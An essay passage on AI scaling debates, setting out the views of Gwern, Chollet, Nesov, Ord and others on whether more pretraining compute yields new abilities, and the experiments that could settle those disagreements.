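Gwern and Pachocki expect models to gain the abilities they lack once pretraining loss is low enough. Chollet expects some of those abilities to require adaptation that models don't learn from pretraining.

A scaling ladder close to the frontier could help settle this, if the developer gave every model the same post-training and tested it on games or puzzles unlike any it might have seen in training. If scores rose steadily as the loss fell, Chollet would have reason to accept that pretraining teaches some adaptation. If scores stayed flat over two orders of magnitude while the loss fell as predicted, Gwern would have reason to doubt that the last bits contain this ability.

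### How many orders of magnitude away are they?

People who agree that scaling would eventually work can still disagree about whether it would work by 2030, because they differ on how much more compute it would take. Finnveden's range of three to six orders of magnitude was for tests that GPT-3 could already partly do. Patel's sceptic thought it would take nearly ten orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 had. Nesov allows for the possibility that one order of magnitude does little and the next one or two do a lot.

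This makes Nesov's view hard to test soon. A disappointing model with ten times GPT-4.5's compute would not contradict it. A run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be a fairer test, provided the developer also gave the model good reasoning training. If that model did little better than a GPT-4.5-sized model with the same reasoning training, Nesov would have to lower his estimate of how much scale helps.

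Ord would have reason to change his mind sooner if developers published results from models trained with the same recipe and increasing compute, and each tenfold increase in compute brought as much practical improvement as it did before GPT-4. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 isn't enough, because Ord doesn't count better pretraining methods as scaling, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the fall came from compute.

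### Will anyone scale pretraining alone?

Even the strongest advocates of scale expected developers to go beyond pretraining. In his 2020 essay, Gwern imagined a model 100 times larger that also learned from video and formed the core of a planning agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. He wrote in a note added in 2025 that this is roughly what happened. Patel's 70% also depends on algorithms and hardware improving.

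The fourth view holds that pretraining and reasoning make each other more valuable, so a fixed recipe leaves out much of the expected benefit. Anthropic's reported use of Claude 3.5 Opus fits neither reading of "alone", because users benefited from the larger model through another model's post-training.

If an older and a newer base model received identical post-training and then scored about the same on benchmarks where models score near zero, people who expect large gains from resumed pretraining would have to explain why a better base model added so little. If only the newer model rose above near-zero scores, and the two base models differed only in scale, Ord would have reason to give pretraining more credit.
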